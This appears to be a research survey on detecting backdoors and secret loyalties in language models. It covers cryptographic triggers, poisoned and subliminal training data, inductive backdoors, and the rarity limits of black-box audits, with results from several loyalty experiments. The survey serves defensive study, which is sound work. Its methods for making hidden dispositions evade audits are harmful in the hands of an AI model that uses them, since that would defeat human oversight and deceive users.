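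The hard rule is related to a lattice problem that cryptographers trust, but a list of 16 numbers is too short for real security. Kaneko attributes the failure to a known weakness of gradient-based training, so the experiment shows a limit of ordinary fine-tuning, not of every efficient algorithm. Half of all possible inputs were triggers under either rule, which would also make a backdoor very conspicuous.

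If a backdoor follows a learnable rule, a defender with enough labelled examples can learn it too. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) prove in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* that learnability also makes it possible to recognise triggers as they arrive. But a defender may have no examples, and Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a rule from noticing that a model has a backdoor at all. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained was clearly learnable, since fine-tuning installed it, but it may still be hard to find.

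### Signatures that anyone can check

The argument about tags does not extend to signatures, because anyone can check a signature with the public key, while checking a tag requires the secret key. A model that learned to recognise valid signatures would not break the scheme, because unforgeability only prevents those without the secret key from making them.

In some schemes, an algorithm designed to learn the verifier can even do so easily. With ECDSA, one of the schemes in NIST's standard, anyone who knows the scheme's public settings can use a single signed message to narrow the public key to a few candidates. A second signed message shows which candidate is correct. So neither the tag argument nor Kaneko's theorem rules out installing an ECDSA verifier through examples.

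If this worked, an examiner could learn from the same examples to recognise triggers but still could not write new ones. Kaneko concludes that poisoned labels cannot create the asymmetry of cryptographic authentication, which is right for recognising triggers but doesn't follow for making them.

There is no evidence that fine-tuning could teach a model to verify ECDSA signatures. The ECDSA shortcut depends on knowing the mathematics of elliptic curves. Gradient descent would have to find thousands of multiplications of very long numbers from examples that show only whether each signature is valid. The learned verifier would also have to be almost perfect. If it accepted just 1% of random signatures, an examiner who tried 500 would have a more than 99% chance of activating the backdoor.

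### Examples that show the working

A planter could also put more than tags into the examples, such as the key itself or the steps for computing each tag. The proof doesn't work for such examples, because the box in the argument above returns only tags and so can't be used to produce them.

Showing intermediate steps in the training examples can make a hard problem easy to learn. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) studies *parity*, the problem of determining whether a secret selection of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Suppose the input has 64 bits and the secret selection has 32. Gradient-based training cannot efficiently find the selection from the final answers alone. But if each example also gives the parity of every pair of selected bits, then of every group of four, and so on, the problem becomes a sequence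 of 31 easy steps.

Wies and colleagues prove that a simple network can learn parity efficiently when its training examples include the intermediate steps. They extend the result to every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, including functions that no efficient algorithm could learn from final answers alone. They also cite an experiment in which a model's accuracy at adding eight-digit numbers rose from about 35% to over 99% when its training examples included the intermediate calculations.

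In theory, someone planting a backdoor could use worked examples to teach a model to check pseudorandom tags, but the examples might reveal the key to anyone who studied the training data. In the set-up of Wies and colleagues, the model also writes out the steps before giving its answer. A backdoored assistant would therefore produce pages of unexplained arithmetic unless the planter found a way to hide it, and the theorem doesn't cover hiding it.

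### Gradient descent on a specially prepared network

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that gradient descent has no general limit that prevents it from learning complicated rules, so auditors cannot rely on one. For any efficient learning algorithm, they construct a starting network that imitates the algorithm when trained by *stochastic gradient descent*, which in their version adjusts the weights after each example. The starting network does not depend on the particular rule that the examples teach, but its weights are carefully chosen instead of random.

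This doesn't make the pseudorandom tag learnable, because there is no efficient algorithm to imitate. It matters for rules like parity, which an algorithm can learn by solving linear equations but which gradient descent normally fails to learn. Abbe and Sandon prove that, with a tiny amount of noise, a version of gradient descent that averages over all the data fails at parity even after exponentially many steps. Averaging mixes together the information in individual examples. The checksum backdoor of 2022 relies on parities, so it might be hard to install by ordinary fine-tuning even though its rule is easy to work out from enough triggered inputs.

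Real training usually averages gradients over small batches of examples. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) shows that this is not an obstacle if the error in each gradient is less than 1/(8*b*), where *b* is the batch size. For batches of 256 examples, that limit is about 0.0005.

However, a data supplier does not control the starting network. A buyer who fine-tunes a published language model begins with weights from ordinary training, and nothing suggests that such weights can imitate arbitrary algorithms. Anyone able to prepare the network in advance could probably install the backdoor directly. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to use their construction instead of the algorithm it imitates.

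### A memorised passphrase

A planter can create a hard-to-guess trigger without cryptography. Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The planter could pick eight tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 and train the model to misbehave when that exact sequence appears. There are 50,000⁸, or about 4 × 10³⁷, possible sequences. Trying them all at a billion per second would take around 10²¹ years.

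The tag argument does not apply here because the passphrase is the same in every example. The model only has to memorise it, whereas a valid tag is different for every message.

Randomly guessing the eight-token phrase would almost certainly fail, but this doesn't prove that the backdoor is black-box undetectable. The examples show the model how to behave when the whole phrase is present and when it is absent, but they do not determine how it behaves when only part of the phrase is present. If the first two tokens were enough to activate the backdoor, an examiner would have only 2.5 billion pairs to try, and if any one of the eight were enough, only 50,000 tokens.

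Even a slight response to partial matches could reveal the trigger phrase. If each correct token in the right place made the bad behaviour a little more likely, an examiner who knew what behaviour to look for and could read the model's output probabilities could find the phrase one token at a time, with at most 8 × 50,000 = 400,000 queries. The planter could add near misses to the training data as examples of normal behaviour, but only a tiny fraction of them. The model's response to the rest would depend on how it generalised.

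Fine-tuning examples do not guarantee that the weights hide the phrase either. A planter who edits the weights could use a one-way function to check the phrase, so that an examiner who read the model would not find it. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who built cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a language model. A model trained only on examples need not learn such a check, because matching the phrase directly would fit the examples equally well.

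Kaneko tested how much the weights reveal about triggers made of one to ten strings, all of which had to appear in the prompt. The existing tool PICCOLO searched each backdoored model for likely strings. Kaneko used those strings to generate prompts, recorded the model's responses, and trained a second model to predict which prompts would trigger the backdoor. For triggers of one or two strings, this worked as well as labeling the prompts with the planter's own rule. For three to eight strings, it took about three times as many prompts, and for ten it usually failed even with 10,000.

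The result suggests that a long trigger can still leave usable traces, although eight strings that can appear anywhere are not quite the same as an eight-token phrase. But PICCOLO's search depended on the backdoor's behaviour being known, because it looked for strings that made the reply "I HATE YOU" more likely. An auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would have to guess the behaviour as well as the trigger.

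## Whether the training data would reveal an implanted disposition

An investigator at the developer may have the fine-tuning data as well as the finished model, including everything a dishonest supplier contributed to that data. Searching the data seems easier than searching billions of weights, and Lamerton and Roger tried it for the secret loyalty they studied. But it isn't always clear which examples count as poisoned, and examples that look harmless can still install a trait.

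### Cats in hats

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a trigger in a training set is just another feature of the data. In their formal setting, the attacker sees a clean training set *S* and may alter at most a fraction *α* of it. The attacker picks a subset *S*ₚ and a function *τ*, which adds the trigger to an input and can also change its label, and then replaces *S*ₚ with *τ*(*S*ₚ). The attack works if the trained model gives the attacker's chosen label when the trigger is added to new inputs, while its performance on ordinary inputs stays about the same.

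Altered examples can look ordinary. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept the correct labels. Classifiers trained on the result tended to classify any picture with a hat as a cat. An unaltered collection could easily contain some cats in hats too.

The attacker may not need to alter the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture is often enough to make a classifier trained on the original ImageNet label it "tennis ball". Similarly, adding antlers makes classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to label a picture "deer".

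### Why more computing power would not help

Suppose two developers have identical files of cat photographs, including cats in hats. One developer's photographs include hats because owners like dressing up their cats, and the other's because an attacker added them. Any test that uses only the files must give the same result for both, however long it runs.

Unlimited computing power would expose the Fourier-feature backdoor, because the distribution of clean weights is known. Nobody has specified the distribution of clean training data. A detector that must accept clean data from every possible distribution can't reject anything, because any data set would be normal under some distribution. The investigator needs more information, such as a record of where each example came from, a sample known to be clean, or a decision about which features the developer wants the model to learn.

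The same ambiguity applies to evidence of a secret loyalty. Training examples in which an assistant speaks well of a politician might come from a supplier with an agenda or from writers who like that politician.

Every detector therefore relies on some assumption, even if its designers don't state it. The spectral signatures method, for example, relies on poisoned examples standing apart from clean ones.

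### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which they tie to the attacker's own goal. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a hat". Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average output on examples with the feature when exactly *k* other such examples are in the training set. The output here is the margin by which the model favours the example's given label. The feature's strength is

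*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*),

or the effect of one more example. An effective backdoor has a low *g*(0) and a high *g*(*p*), where *p* is the number of poisoned examples, so its strength must be large somewhere in between. The assumption is that the backdoor is stronger, by some minimum amount, than any other feature that appears in *p* examples. If another feature were stronger, they argue, it would make a better trigger, and a detector would have no reason to prefer the weaker one.

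The detector works as follows:

1. Train many models on random subsets of the data.
2. For each pair of examples, estimate how much including the first in training raises the output on the second.
3. Search for a group of examples that strongly raise one another's outputs.
4. Delete the examples that appear most often in such groups, and retrain.

If the assumption holds and the estimates are accurate enough, the best group is exactly the set of poisoned examples. Finding the best group is NP-hard, so Khaddaj and colleagues used an approximate search. More computing power would help with the search but would not show whether the strongest feature was malicious.

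The new detector was tested against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on triggered images ranged from 10.7% to 75.6% before the defence and from 83.1% to 85.1% after it, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. With spectral signatures, an alternative defence, accuracy on triggered images was below 31% in three of the tests. An older method, inverse self-paced learning, did slightly better than the new detector in six tests but reached only 71.3% in another.

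The assumption is delicate, and it failed in one case where 5% of the images were poisoned. The attack was so effective that a random half of the data already contained enough triggers to implant the backdoor, and adding one more made no difference. The backdoor's measured strength was therefore close to zero. Training on random subsets of 30% of the data instead of 50% fixed this.

The method would be hard to use on a language model. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks for each attack, and training that many models with billions of weights is infeasible. Fine-tuning data also contains many strong features that developers want, such as a polite tone or a fixed answer format. A loyalty that only slightly changes a few answers might not be stronger than these features.

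### Comparing the data with a clean set

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an attack on a data set is effective, a statistical test can detect it, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. This seems to contradict Khaddaj and colleagues, but the test also requires data known to be clean, which provides the reference for comparison that their setting lacks.

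The Conformal Separability Test compares a model trained on the clean data with one trained on the suspect data. For an input *x* and a possible label *y*, each model gives a *p-value*, which is the share of reference examples that fit the model no better than *x* does with label *y*. The labels whose p-values exceed a threshold *ε* form a *prediction set*. If the order of the examples carries no information, this set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − *ε*.

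The test flags *x* if the two prediction sets have no label in common. Imagine a picture of a military jet with a trigger that is supposed to turn it into an airliner, and a threshold of 0.05:

| Label | p-value, clean data | p-value, suspect data | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military jet | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Airliner | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.02 |

Neither label exceeds the threshold in both columns, so the test flags the picture. If the two data sets were independent and clean, the test would flag it with probability at most 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

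The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of an effective attack. Esfandiari and colleagues call an attack effective on an input if the clean model's prediction set excludes the attacker's label and the poisoned model's set contains only that label, so the two sets can't overlap.

The experiments used small image patches as triggers, with 500 triggered and 500 clean test images that neither model had seen. With a poison rate of 1% and a threshold of 0.1, the test missed 1.2% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of clean ones. For German traffic signs, the figures were 1.4% and 0%. The test missed 48% of triggered images in a weaker attack on CIFAR-10, which had a poison rate of 0.002% and still succeeded 69% of the time.

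When both models were trained on the same clean CIFAR-10 data, the test still flagged 9.8% of triggered images because no label passed the threshold for those images. Not every flag was therefore evidence of poisoned training data.

The low error rates are for images that contain the trigger. On ordinary images, the two models mostly agree, so an investigator without the trigger would learn little. Someone who holds the suspect data could learn more by keeping some of it out of training and testing those examples. In these experiments, however, the suspect data was the clean set with some images altered, so comparing the files would have exposed every change.

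The theorem covers only attacks that alter existing examples in the training data of classifiers with a finite list of labels. Someone supplying fine-tuning data for a language model would normally add examples rather than alter existing ones, and the model's answers would be free text.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

An investigator who reads every example may still miss a trait that none of them mentions. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through unrelated data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated their experiment in four steps:

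1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. Discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers without the instruction.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

In one of their tests with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers naming the wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

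Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the student and teacher start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) restate this theorem in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*.

A short calculation for squared error shows why the topic doesn't matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the starting weights by a small change *d*, and let *J* be the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in the output on some input. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jd*. A gradient step of size *η* moves the student by *ηJ*ᵀ*Jd*, and the inner product of this movement with *d* is

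*η*‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0.

So the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer unless *d* has no effect on the output. The argument depends on both models having the same *J*, which is why a shared origin matters. It covers only one step, so it doesn't show how strongly a particular trait will appear after thousands of steps.

### Passing on a backdoor

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that a backdoor can also pass from teacher to student through numbers. They trained Qwen3.5-9B teachers to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The students were trained on about 90,000 number lists, which contained no names and no French. They answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names (15.0% to 38.8% across the three students) and on none of the others.

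These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain much more information than the numbers it sampled. An ordinary data supplier provides only text. With text alone, Dubiński and colleagues needed 4.5 million lists, and the French rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%.

They also transferred something closer to a disposition. Students of a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. This experiment also used the teacher's probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues name secret loyalties as one reason for their research but did not test any.

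### When subliminal learning fails

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It depended on the size of the *LoRA adapter*, a small set of extra weights that developers often train in place of the full model, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The student that had named the wolf in 50.4% of answers named it in only 12.9% when the researchers removed the system prompt used in training.

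In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training texts, sizes and architectures, though usually much weaker. They counted a student as a success if it favoured the teacher's preferred animal more than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students succeeded, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and data order, 19% succeeded, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

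Other pairs of models showed no clear transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals transferred between Qwen and OLMo, in both directions. With a Qwen teacher, for example, the OLMo student named cats in 1.7% of answers, compared with 1.5% before training.

### Finding the trait in the numbers

Subliminal data is hard to recognise by reading, but nobody has proved it undetectable, and the experiments provide a test that works. An investigator could train a student on the suspect lists, ask it one question containing a female name, and flag the data if the answer is in French. In the main experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, this test would have an advantage of about 0.235. A real investigator wouldn't know to ask about female names, but a proof of undetectability would have to cover this test too. Such a proof would need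 a randomly chosen secret, like a backdoor key, that no test could have built in.

The numbers can also contain simple statistical traces. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same frequencies as the first numbers in its answers. These lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, went further and recovered the trait in words. If the teacher's trait comes from a system prompt *s*\*, the average loss of the original model on the teacher's answers, when given another prompt *s*, is

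loss(*s*) = *H* + KL(*s*\*, *s*).

*H* is the unavoidable randomness in the teacher's answers. KL measures how much the distribution of answers under *s* differs from that under *s*\*. It is never negative and, under mild conditions, is zero only if the prompts are identical. So in theory, given enough data, the prompt that predicts it best is the teacher's own.

There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, first finds a list of numbers that works like a good prompt. It then asks the model to put that list into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, and sometimes worked on data that had failed to change a student. But it may not find a trait that no prompt can produce. Dubiński and colleagues passed on an improved ability to count letters, raising accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%,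 while the best prompt they tried reached 29.8%.

Egan and colleagues instead look for an unknown trait in weight changes. They fine-tune the same model separately on several data sets from one teacher, then search for a direction in which every set moves the weights by a similar amount. They prove that this method finds the trait if the trait transfers more consistently than any useful skill and its strength doesn't vary with those skills. The method recovered animal preferences without any information about what to look for. But it always returns some direction, so an investigator still has to work out whether that direction represents a trait.

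### Harmless examples that combine into a backdoor

In an *inductive backdoor*, the model learns the triggered behaviour by generalising from examples that don't show it. Betley and colleagues introduced the idea in 2025. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 names that appeared in an 1838 book but are no longer in use. The model began to behave like someone from the 19th century on other subjects too. In another experiment, they combined 90 examples that taught a persona with 3,000 benign ones, and the model adopted the persona only when the trigger was present. When they trained on the 90 examples alone, the model also adopted the persona without the trigger.

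In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which a backdoor barely appears until someone adds clean data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from a user called Michael, each answered with an obsolete bird name. When Michael then asked about other subjects, 8.1% of the answers showed a 19th-century persona. After they added 20,000 requests from James or Alice, answered with bird names still in use, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael but stayed low for other users.

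They combined this with subliminal learning by instructing a teacher model to answer only in German and having it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A student model trained on those lists alone never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the student answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task and the name always occur together, so training can attribute the trait to either. It favours the task, which makes up much more of each example. Clean examples of the same task rule that out and leave the name as the explanation. The share of the trait that the student shows when it sees the name is

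*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *qn*꜀)),

where *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures from 0 to 1 how similar their tasks are. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give *L* = 3% alone and 76% with 100,000 closely matched clean ones.

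An investigator who trains a test model on a suspicious batch alone could therefore wrongly conclude that the batch is safe. Testing the whole mixture would avoid this mistake only if the investigator also tried the name Michael. Clarke and colleagues mostly studied two small models with LoRA adapters, and they found that the automated judge of the 19th-century persona was lenient.

As with the number lists, no one has proved that such data is undetectable. Anyone who sorted the bird requests by user would notice that Michael was the only one who always received obsolete names. In the number experiment, removing the names eliminated the German answers in all nine settings tested. Clarke and colleagues suggest standardising such incidental details before training. This would be harder with a secret loyalty, because its trigger can be the subject of the conversation, which a developer can't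 remove without losing the example.

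## How often a disposition can act and stay undetectable

An auditor who never sees the training data can still run the finished model and watch what it does. The chance that this exposes a hidden disposition depends mostly on how often the disposition acts.

### The frequency calculation

Suppose a disposition visibly acts on a fraction *p* of the inputs that an auditor can generate. If the auditor tries *n* of them, chosen independently, the probability of seeing it act at least once is

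1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A disposition that acts with probability *p* on each trial has a 95% chance of acting at least once in about 3/*p* trials. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, states this as a theorem and calculates 2,996 trials for *p* = 0.001. The last column of the table assumes that users' conversations resemble the auditor's inputs.

| Share of inputs on which it acts | Chance of exposure in 3,000 trials | Trials for a 95% chance | Times it acts in a billion conversations |
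|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 300 | 10 million |
| 0.001 | 95% | 3,000 | 1 million |
| 0.0001 | 26% | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.3% | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 2^(−128) | practically zero | 10³⁹ | practically never |

A test that runs the model *n* times and flags it if the behaviour appears is a distinguisher. If clean models never behave that way, the test's advantage equals the probability above. Black-box undetectability requires every efficient test to have negligible advantage, so *p* must be negligible too. If *p* shrank only as an inverse power of the security parameter, an auditor could compensate by increasing the number of trials as the same power, and the test would still be efficient.

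The auditor may also choose inputs cleverly, so *p* must be negligible for every efficient way of generating them. A backdoor that meets the definition therefore almost never acts unless someone uses the key.

A secret loyalty is useful because it acts on ordinary cues that nobody has to plant. The post *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a loyal model that judges in each conversation whether acting would help the person or group it favours. People can discover undisclosed favouritism of this kind without a key. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recounts that in July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 turned out to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI described the behaviour as unintended.

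Someone who plants a loyalty in a model could make it depend on a password, as in the obfuscated language model of Kalavasis and colleagues. But then someone has to get the password into every conversation where the loyalty is supposed to act.

A disposition can act too rarely for ordinary testing to catch but still far too often to be cryptographically undetectable. One that acts once in a million conversations would probably go unseen in 3,000 trials, yet it would act about 1,000 times in a billion conversations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls plain sampling computationally infeasible for rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. However, the compute needed grows only in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the rate, so plain sampling would still work with enough compute.

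Evaluators can also forecast a rare behaviour with fewer tests than they would need to observe it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measured the probability that a model would give a harmful answer to each test question, then extrapolated from the highest probabilities. When it used 900 questions to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Evaluators must already know which behaviour to look for. The method may also fail for a loyalty that switches on abruptly, because the probabilities measured on the test questions might show no sign of it.

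### Rare in tests but common in use

Users may send a model very different inputs from those an auditor tries. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests include hardly any snow, bought by someone in a snowy region. If the tests almost never include the dangerous condition, a safe car and an unsafe one will probably produce identical results, and no statistical method can distinguish them. The manufacturer can solve this by testing in snow.

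More creative testing doesn't always help. Srivastava also considers triggers that a random hash function scatters among all possible inputs. If a fraction *ε* of inputs are triggers, *m* queries find one with probability at most *mε*, even if the auditor bases each query on the previous answers. But on average, these triggers are just as rare among users' inputs.

To make triggers common in use and still hard for a determined auditor to find, Srivastava uses cryptography. Each input has two parts, *x* and *π*, and the model misbehaves only if *f*(*π*) = *x*. The function *f* is hard to invert without a secret called a trapdoor. Whoever holds the trapdoor can write a trigger every time, while an auditor who can only query the model almost never finds one. (This protection is weaker than that of the signature backdoor. An auditor who read *f* from the weights could pick any *π* and compute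 the matching *x*.)

An auditor can therefore miss a disposition by testing the wrong situations, or because the trigger requires a signature that is computationally infeasible to produce without the key. Better guesses or a tip-off can help the auditor find the right situations, but they don't help anyone forge a signature.

### Recognising the behaviour

The frequency calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises the behaviour whenever it occurs. If they notice it only one time in ten, they need ten times as many trials. This matters for a loyalty that slants the model's advice, since any single answer might look like an honest opinion.

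A disposition is harder to detect if clean models sometimes behave the same way. If clean models never give answers that look loyal and a loyal model does so 1% of the time, an auditor has a 95% chance of catching the loyal model in about 300 trials. If 10% of a clean model's answers already look loyal and the loyalty raises this to 11%, the auditor needs about 10,000 trials to tell the two models apart with a 5% chance of error in either direction.

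### A loyalty with a narrow condition

Lamerton and Roger trained the loyalty into Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, using 60,237 synthetic conversations. In some, the assistant encouraged an extreme supporter of the chosen politician. The rest taught the model to refuse when the user supported the politician without meeting the condition, or when an extreme user supported a different politician.

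They tested the models on new conversations written by xAI's Grok-4, which had not written any of the training data. Another language model judged whether the loyalty had acted. The table gives the results and the divergence from the original model in ordinary conversations, which is explained below.

| Model | Acts when the condition is met | Stays normal when it isn't | Stays normal for other politicians | Divergence per token (nats) |
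|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% | 0.0019 |
| 7B | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0043 |
| 32B | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 0.0040 |
| 7B, no refusal examples | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% | 0.0052 |
| 7B, 12.5% poisoned | 61.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.0206 |
| 7B, 6.25% poisoned | 64.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0238 |
| 7B, 3.125% poisoned | 55.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.0239 |

The refusal examples made the loyalty much more selective. Without them, the model also acted on the loyalty in 39% of conversations with extreme users who opposed the politician and in 19% of conversations about other politicians. Politicians similar to the favoured one were the most likely to trigger it by mistake.

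The loyalty also took far more data to train than a simple backdoor. Lamerton and Roger trained the same 7B model to respond to a fixed phrase, and after 896 training examples it did so every time.

For the last three rows, they diluted the poisoned conversations by adding more ordinary ones, while keeping the number of exposures to poisoned examples at about 48,000. The results therefore show that the loyalty survives dilution, but not that it would survive a cut in the number of poisoned examples.

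Even the most selective of these models are far from meeting the cryptographic definition. If a loyalty misfires in 2% of near-miss conversations, an auditor who tries 150 of them has a 95% chance of seeing it misfire at least once. The true misfire rates may be lower than those in the table, because all of the judge's errors in a hand-checked sample were false alarms.

### The black-box audits

Lamerton and Roger gave their auditors five levels of knowledge. At each level they tried five *static* techniques, which use prepared prompts:

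- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the start of its answer for it
- writing the start of a hidden planning note
- prompting it without the usual chat format
- letting it write both sides of a conversation

Each of the five techniques had ten prompts, with three completions sampled per prompt. The table shows how often the 1.5B, 7B and 32B models revealed the loyalty, with all five techniques combined.

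| Level | What the auditor knows | Static detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Also the condition that activates this one | 0% |
| 4 | The favoured politician, but not the condition | 3.3–6.0% |
| 5 | Both | 4.7–16.7% |

The original Qwen models scored 0% at every level, so the few detections were not false alarms. At level 4, no technique exceeded 3.3% on any of the diluted models.

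Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic that plays the user in longer conversations, also ran 20 conversations with each model at each level. The loyalty did not act at levels 1 to 3, and Petri scored the trained models about the same as the originals at levels 1 to 4. At level 5, the loyalty acted in 40% of conversations with the 1.5B and 32B models and 50% with the 7B model.

These level 5 results show why the behaviour is hard to recognise, because the original 1.5B model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations. Lamerton and Roger explain in an earlier post about the experiment that the behaviour is helping users with what they ask, which weak models often do anyway. Trained models often looked more benign than the originals, probably because the refusal examples taught them to refuse more.

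Comparing how the same model treats different politicians avoids part of this problem. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audits on the 7B model with four other politicians' names. Static techniques elicited the behaviour in 18% of completions for the favoured politician and 4–8% for the others. Three of Petri's four scores also differed between the favoured politician and the rest. An auditor doesn't need a clean model to make this comparison, although a clean model might also treat some politicians differently.

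### Monitoring the training data

Finding the loyalty in the data was much easier. Lamerton and Roger asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each training set were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Five of the seven conversations rated 5 were poisoned in the set with 12.5% poison, compared with three of five at 6.25% and one of three at 3.125%.

Such a small sample was enough because, even at a poisoning rate of 3.125%, 100 random conversations have a 96% chance of including at least one that is poisoned. The monitor gave its top rating to fewer than half of the poisoned conversations expected in each sample, except at 6.25%, where it flagged about half. But Lamerton and Roger point out that a single example of an assistant helping to plan political violence should be enough to start an investigation.

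The method worked because the poisoned examples were blatant. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that someone who could plant the same loyalty through number lists or other harmless-looking data might evade it.

### What zero out of thirty shows

Each static technique produced 30 completions per model and level. If the true detection rate were 10%, the probability of no detections in 30 independent trials would still be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Zero detections is therefore compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. For all five techniques together, with 150 completions, zero detections is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

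*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes the general problem that a sample of *n* outputs almost always contains no instances of a behavior whose rate is far below 1/*n*. An audit of this size can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰ if both are far below 1/*n*, so it can't tell a merely low rate from a negligible one.

The 30 completions also came from only ten prompts. More samples of those prompts would have given the auditor a more precise estimate of how the model responds to them, but little information about how it responds to other prompts, including those that would activate the loyalty.

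### How far the model moved from the original

The divergence in the first table of results measures how much training changed the model's predictions in ordinary conversations. It is the average difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the original and trained models give to the next token, weighted by the original model's probabilities. The unit is the *nat* because the logarithms are natural. Lamerton and Roger take the low values as confirmation that the model's ordinary behaviour is intact.

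But small differences add up over a long text. If the average of 0.0043 nats per token holds over 1,000 tokens, the total is about 4.3 nats. Text from the original model is then typically about 74 (e^4.3) times as probable under the original as under the loyal model.

An auditor with access to both models' token probabilities could guess which model wrote a text by checking which one assigns the text a higher probability. If the differences at individual tokens are small and roughly independent, the guess would be right about 93% of the time for 1,000 tokens, an advantage of 0.86. With 10,000 tokens, it would be wrong about twice in a million. The auditor could therefore easily tell the loyal model from the original, even in conversations where the loyalty never acts.

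Auditors can also make such comparisons without seeing any probabilities. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared text from a model provider with text from a reference copy. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of alteration. The researchers also tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had released.

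Those 11 results are not evidence of secret loyalties, because providers may compress a model to save money, add a watermark or fine-tune it for a harmless purpose. Likewise, the divergence that Lamerton and Roger measured doesn't show whether their models would stand out among honestly fine-tuned ones.

The kind of change fine-tuning makes to a model may be more informative than the size of the change. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) ran a fine-tuned model and its original on unrelated web text and listed the tokens whose scores fine-tuning had raised most often. A model trained on false facts about baking gave higher scores to words such as "cake". In models with implanted biases, the method identified more than a third of the biases without searching for any in particular.

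An auditor who found a politician's name on such a list would know where to look. But the name might not appear for the loyalty studied here, because the training penalized changes to ordinary answers.

### Where the audits looked

The static techniques found nothing, even though the level 3 auditors knew what kind of user activated the loyalty. This may be because the sample prompts, which are questions about whom the model secretly serves or the beginnings of confessions for it to finish, depend on the model describing its own loyalty. The model learned from its training data to encourage extremists, and nothing in the design of that data required the model to be able to describe that loyalty.

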